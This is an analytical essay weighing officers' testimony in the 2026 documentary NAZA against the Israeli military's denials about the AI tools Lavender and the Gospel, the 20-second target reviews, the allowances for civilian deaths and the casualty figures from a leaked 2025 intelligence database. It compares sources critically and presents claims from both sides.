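*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and had already published some of the testimony in +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. The Lavender report appeared during those three years, so some of its six sources are probably in the film, though the directors do not say which, if any. Treating all 24 as new witnesses would therefore probably count some people twice.

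Much of what the officers describe was public by 2024, including the bombing of family homes, the strikes on absent targets and the allowance of 20 civilian deaths. Most of the new detail concerns phones. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports officers' claims that the military gathered data from thousands of hacked phones, and that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger a strike. If so, the words used to place the target at home also showed that a child might be with him. One officer told the film's directors that in hundreds of cases he cleared a bombing knowing that a family was at home, with the television on or a baby crying.

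Screen Daily, citing the film, reports that the military considered a "15% error rate" acceptable. This does not conflict with the 10 percent in the Lavender report, which is the error rate found in a check, not the rate the military would accept. It is unclear whether the 15 percent refers to wrongly marked people, wrong houses or absent targets. Abraham told the magazine that mistakes were not the main issue, because most of the killing was deliberate.

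Abraham told Balmer that a strike could sometimes involve "500 NAZA", which is the largest number connected with the film and the most doubtful. The military replied that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza that it expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians. The highest figure for one strike in the 2024 report was about 300. The order that Kingsley found used 500 as a limit for a whole day.

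The military also complains that the film's accounts of strikes include no dates, places or casualty figures, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). This is a serious weakness because no one can compare the testimony with a particular attack. The problem applies much less to the 2024 report, which named Farhat and Nofal and dated the strikes, or to Kingsley's work with military records. The military wrote its reply without a copy of the film, which it says the directors refused to provide, and relied partly on a representative who had attended a screening. It also says the witnesses saw only the early stages of the targeting process.

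Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was the aim of the strikes. The military answers that international law requires it to estimate civilian harm, and that the directors have turned these estimates into evidence of indifference. Making an estimate does not show an intention to kill, but how officers used the estimates matters more. The testimony shows that they approved strikes knowing that civilians would die, but most of it does not show that they wanted those deaths.

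### The dispute over proportionality

Sarah Harrison objected that no single number of deaths can be proportionate for a whole category of targets. Her objection follows from the proportionality rule, because the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage both vary from strike to strike. A legal expert at the US State Department told the Guardian that they had "never remotely heard" of 15 civilian deaths being acceptable for one militant, especially a low-ranking one. If officers treated the allowance as sufficient, as A. says, they skipped a judgement that the law required. That does not make every strike disproportionate, and Harrison said that 15 deaths might sometimes be lawful.

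The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says in its published account of its intelligence technology that commanders must assess proportionality "in relation to each specific strike, and not categorically", and it told the New York Times that its directives add to the law and do not replace it. This procedure would answer Harrison's objection if officers followed it in October 2023, which A. and others dispute. Even an officer who followed it carefully would weigh the wrong number of deaths against the target's value if he expected five deaths but 25 people were in the house.

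Others defend the limits themselves. The historian Alex Grobman argues that a casualty estimate shows only one side of the legal comparison. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a reply to Kingsley's investigation, similarly argues that a strike below the limit may be disproportionate, that a strike above it may be lawful, and that a limit is not a quota. The last point helps correct some of the film's publicity. Szor told Screen Daily that a system with 40,000 targets and "at least 20" permitted deaths for each would kill all of Gaza's citizens. Those figures imply 800,000 deaths, more than ten times the 73,000 that Gaza's health authorities have reported, so the average strike cannot have come near the limit. Abraham's sources also said "up to" 20, not "at least" 20.

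The number of deaths alone cannot prove that a strike was lawful or unlawful. Somebody also had to judge the military advantage, and the officers' descriptions of junior militants suggest that it was small. The officers called these men unimportant and did not think they were worth a guided bomb. A defender of the policy could reply that guided bombs were scarce, that Israel might need them against Hezbollah, and that killing thousands of ordinary fighters weakens an army even if each of them matters little. But it is difficult to see how killing a junior militant could justify 15 or 20 civilian deaths if it did not justify the price of a guided bomb.

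Killing a family while the target is elsewhere brings no military advantage, but the law judges a commander by what he could reasonably expect when he approved the attack. For the house bombed at 3 a.m., the legal question is therefore whether anyone could have checked again in the seven hours after the target was last known to be there.

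## The military's denial, the official records and the dispute over the machine's role

The Israeli military has responded to the officers' account several times since April 2024, but it has not always denied the same things. Its two main responses are a reply to the Guardian in April 2024 and a statement on intelligence technology from June 2024. It last updated the statement on 19 October 2026, about five weeks after the premiere of *NAZA*.

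### How the military describes Lavender

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. More broadly, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The military similarly told Abraham that it did not use AI to incriminate people and that its software only helped the officers who incriminated them.

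The June statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), sets out who is responsible for each step. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The military calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and says that analysts may not treat a man as a target solely because he is in it. By contrast, it describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests buildings and other objects more likely to have a military link, which analysts must then investigate. The officers say Lavender made similar suggestions about people.

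In its updated statement, the military leaves out the April denial about prediction but denies that Lavender and the Gospel select targets "autonomously" or form the sole basis for choosing one. Abraham's account does not conflict with the denial of autonomy, because the officers in it approved the names, however briefly. But a month before the update, an unnamed military official went further and said that the military does not use AI to produce lists of targets, according to i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026).

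### Where the two accounts conflict

Both sides agree that Lavender exists, that it holds information on suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and that analysts used it when looking for targets. They disagree about what to call it. Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, repeated in April 2024 that it was not a list of people eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found the distinction unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. The difference between a suspect and a confirmed operative matters only if somebody checks whether the suspect is an operative, and the officers say that hardly anyone did.

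In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott, a war crimes researcher, tries to reconcile the two sides. He argues that the military describes what the tools were designed for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what people did under pressure. This explains some of the disagreements, but not the one about prediction. If Lavender only organised what analysts already knew, it could not have rated almost every resident of Gaza. Elliott assumes that a model fills the database with people who match chosen attributes, but the military mentions no such model in either text.

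Lavender could be a database that stores scores from another program, in which case the military's description of it would be accurate but incomplete. That would not make the April denial true, because the denial covered every AI system the military used. A year before the denial, Colonel Yoav had told an audience that his unit ranked people. If the unit ranked only known militants, as Ynet reported, it was not predicting who was a militant. If it also rated other Palestinians, as Abraham says the slides show, and had not since dropped the method, the April denial was either false or relied on a very narrow meaning of "predict".

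The military mostly cites its rules when responding to claims about how officers checked targets. It says its directives require an independent examination of every target, while B. says he spent 20 seconds on each. Both can be true if officers ignored the directives or their superiors let them lapse. Elliott points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. Abraham's sources also dispute what the rules allowed. They say the military gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. The military says its regulations do not allow this. The text of the procedure as it stood in October 2023 would help to settle this dispute, but the military has published only a summary, which describes the regulations now "in force".

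Abraham and the military disagree about who approves a strike, but they may be describing different steps. Abraham writes that an officer spent 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, while the military says that intelligence officers never authorise one. An intelligence officer could have approved the name, and a commander could then have approved the strike.

Elliott doubts that the later steps were careful either. The air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran estimated that the command responsible for Gaza had at most 50 lawyers, and from this Elliott guessed that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. On those figures, each lawyer would have had almost 17 minutes per target. That is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds, and the military had probably vetted some of the targets before the war. A former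 military lawyer named Cox replied under the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. However, the official who spoke to i24NEWS listed legal review as a standard stage of Israeli targeting.

The military does not mention "Where's Daddy?" in either text, or say whether it had software that signalled when a suspect got home.

### The reaction to *NAZA*

The day after the premiere, the IDF said that nobody could verify whether the film's anonymous witnesses had served in the military. It added that soldiers must report violations of the law that they witness, and that this applied to the people in the film. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, called the film "an attack on the State of Israel" and said it relied on "blood libels", according to Israel National News' *IDF Chief responds to ‘Naza’ film* (2026). He promised to use every available tool against it, including legal ones.

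Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that the culture minister accused the directors of treason, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu planned a law to revoke the citizenship of people who defame soldiers. Crowds gathered outside the Szor family's home, and some people chanted for the death penalty. Hardly anyone in Israel had seen the film by then. When the security service Shin Bet asked whether the military had opened an investigation, the military had not done so because its officials had not watched the film. Such threats give witnesses a good reason to stay anonymous, though their anonymity is one of the military's main complaints about them.

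The military's more detailed answer came from the official who spoke to i24NEWS on 24 September. The official described seven stages:

1. Analysts gather and compare intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
3. Planners choose the weapon, the timing and the desired effect.
4. Legal advisers review the plan.
5. A commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.
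6. Staff check new surveillance or intelligence before the strike.
7. A separate unit assesses the result.

The official said that all the film's witnesses had worked in the first stage and had no access to the others. This is hard to reconcile with the military's earlier position that it could not tell whether they had served. A week later, the military said more cautiously that the witnesses "usually" described only the initial stages, as Ben Kimon reported.

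The official also suggested that a witness who spoke of a permitted number of civilian deaths had misunderstood an authorisation threshold, above which a more senior commander had to approve the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* similarly describes a "formula" for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official that was never meant to make approval automatic. Under both explanations, the military did use such numbers, but how much judgement officers exercised below the limit remains in dispute.

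### What intelligence officers could see

Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, makes the best argument for caution about the testimony. Without accusing the witnesses of lying, he says that people who watch suspects, develop targets or estimate casualties do not see everything a commander considers before deciding to attack. Twenty-four witnesses could therefore describe their own work truthfully and still not establish what the whole military was trying to do.

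This weakens several claims. An analyst who recalls an estimate of 20 civilian deaths may not know whether planners later chose a smaller bomb or a different time, or why a commander thought the target was worth the risk. When A. says that proportionality "did not exist" in practice, he is judging decisions that others were supposed to make, although he worked in a target operation room and probably saw more of them than most analysts did. Abraham and Szor's conclusion that the military meant to kill civilians depends even more on what senior commanders thought.

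But many of the most important claims concern the witnesses' own work, which they could describe without knowing a commander's reasoning. B. knew how long he spent on a name and what he checked. The officer who added 1,200 people to the tracking system knew he had done so. Officers who received lists from Lavender could say whether their superiors required them to look at the raw intelligence.

Reviewers at the later stages were also poorly placed to catch a mistaken identity, because a lawyer or commander who reads that a man belongs to Hamas's military wing will judge the strike on that basis. According to a former senior military official cited by the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI, which made the findings hard for them to evaluate. Someone who saw only the start of the process could therefore have known more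 about this kind of error than the person who approved the strike. Second-stage verification might have caught such an error if it was carried out as the official described.

Grobman's objection also does little to weaken Kingsley's investigation, whose sources included people who had vetted, approved or carried out strikes. They confirmed the limit of 20 and the faulty method of estimating who was in a house. However, Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages* reports that, according to defence sources, approval stages had disqualified hundreds of potential targets, some on grounds of proportionality. These sources spoke later in the war, so their account is weak evidence about October 2023, but it does suggest that the later approval stages were more than a formality by the time they spoke.

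### The database leaked in 2025

In August 2025, reporters published figures that they had obtained that May from a classified database in which Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate records members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, it held 47,653 names: 34,973 from Hamas and 12,702 from Islamic Jihad, with a few people in both. By May 2025 the directorate had listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in total. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The reporters treated everyone who was not among the 8,900 as a civilian:

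(53,000 − 8,900) / 53,000 = 83 percent

Counting only the certain deaths raises the civilian share to 86 percent.

The calculation assumes that the directorate had identified every dead militant, but the reporters' own sources said it had not. The database left out operatives whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. The Algemeiner's *ITV’s ‘Breaking Ranks’* makes the same objection more strongly, calling it misleading to subtract confirmed militants from a total that it considers unverifiable. It also misreports the 83 percent as the share of women and children. The objection to the subtraction is sound, and 83 percent is better read as an estimate than as the minimum in the article's headline. The objection to the total is now weaker because Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026.

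The reporters point out that the ministry's total was probably also too low, which could push the civilian share up. Israeli leaders had claimed far more dead militants. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, put the number at 20,000 in January 2025. Intelligence sources said some of the higher claims probably came from an older count by the army's Southern Command, which had no list of names. But even if 20,000 of the 53,000 dead were militants, 62 percent were civilians, well above the 50 percent implied by Netanyahu's claim of a one-to-one ratio.

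The military confirmed that the database existed and did not dispute the figures when +972 Magazine and Local Call first asked about them. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, but did not provide others.

Nobody has shown that this database is Lavender or that it came from Lavender's ratings. Sources said the directorate had compiled it from the armed groups' own documents, which the reporters could not check. The leaked figures also don't show how each person died, so they can't be used to count the deaths that followed from a Lavender rating. But if the military could name only 8,900 dead operatives after 19 months of bombing and ground fighting, it can have confirmed the deaths of at most about a quarter of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked.

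Lavender's list of 37,000 people is longer than the estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 Hamas fighters, but shorter than the database's list of 47,653 members of both groups. Some of those members may have joined during the war, when Hamas recruited 15,000 people, according to an American intelligence estimate. The length of Lavender's list is therefore weaker evidence of a loose definition than the earlier comparison suggested, and the officers' statements about how the definition changed matter more.

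Researchers have not been able to trace the tools' use in individual attacks either. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) found that it was impossible to document when and where the military used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The organisation sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer by September.

### Software or policy

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI gave them the means. The military denies any such intent. Ben Daniel cites a Yedioth Ahronoth report that Halevi told ministers about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved. "I don't care about targets", Netanyahu said,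 and told him to bring down buildings. Within five weeks the military had attacked 15,000 targets. Ben Daniel concludes that AI enabled the military to meet the government's demand for targets, which the old procedures could not do.

The timing supports only part of this argument. Abraham's sources said the military approved Lavender for sweeping use about two weeks into the war. The air force had already hit 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours, and it averaged about 15 an hour over the rest of the first 35 days. Lavender therefore cannot explain the initial pace, although the Gospel may have contributed to it. Automated tools better explain how the military kept going after it had used up its prepared targets, as it had failed to do in 2014 and 2021.

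Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, defends Israel but agrees that the campaign needed AI. She calls automation a "mechanical necessity" for a country that had hostages in Gaza and allies who wanted a quick end to the war. Without Lavender, she argues, Israel would have had to give up individual targeting and flatten whole areas. Netanyahu's reported remark gives her some support, because he was apparently ready to bomb buildings without approved targets. The remark also undermines Ben Daniel's claim that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. But Neustein assumes that Israel needed tens of thousands of targets within weeks. It needed them because the military had decided to pursue every junior operative, and officers who carried out that decision considered many of these men unimportant.

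Other critics worry that focusing on the software understates commanders' responsibility. In +972 Magazine, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called the technology problematic but said that how the military used it came down to "human decisions". The technology writer Brian Merchant argued there that AI gives militaries a rationale for violence they already wanted. RUSI similarly judged that most civilian harm from air strikes was intentional and accounted for, reasoning that Israel had plenty of precision bombs and knew whom its strikes would probably hit. The officers' accounts of scarce guidance kits and badly wrong household estimates count against both premises.

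Software could increase civilian deaths by supplying names and addresses quickly enough to allow more strikes. Commanders decided that junior operatives were worth bombing, that officers could strike them at home, and how many civilian deaths to risk. They could have used the same ratings to choose people for further investigation, as the military says they did. The threshold is harder to attribute to either the software or the commanders, because it is both a software setting and a decision about whom to expose to attack. In the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*, a former intelligence soldier called setting such parameters from an office "the ultimate abdication of responsibility".

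Ben Daniel is more persuasive about how AI made the bombing look lawful. The law applies to each attack separately, so a military that produces thousands of named targets can approve every strike without anyone judging the total. A military lawyer would have found it much harder to approve Netanyahu's demand to bring down buildings than a file with a name, an address and a casualty estimate. The only order known to have limited a whole day's strikes was the cap of 500 endangered civilians a day that Kingsley found, and it lasted two days.
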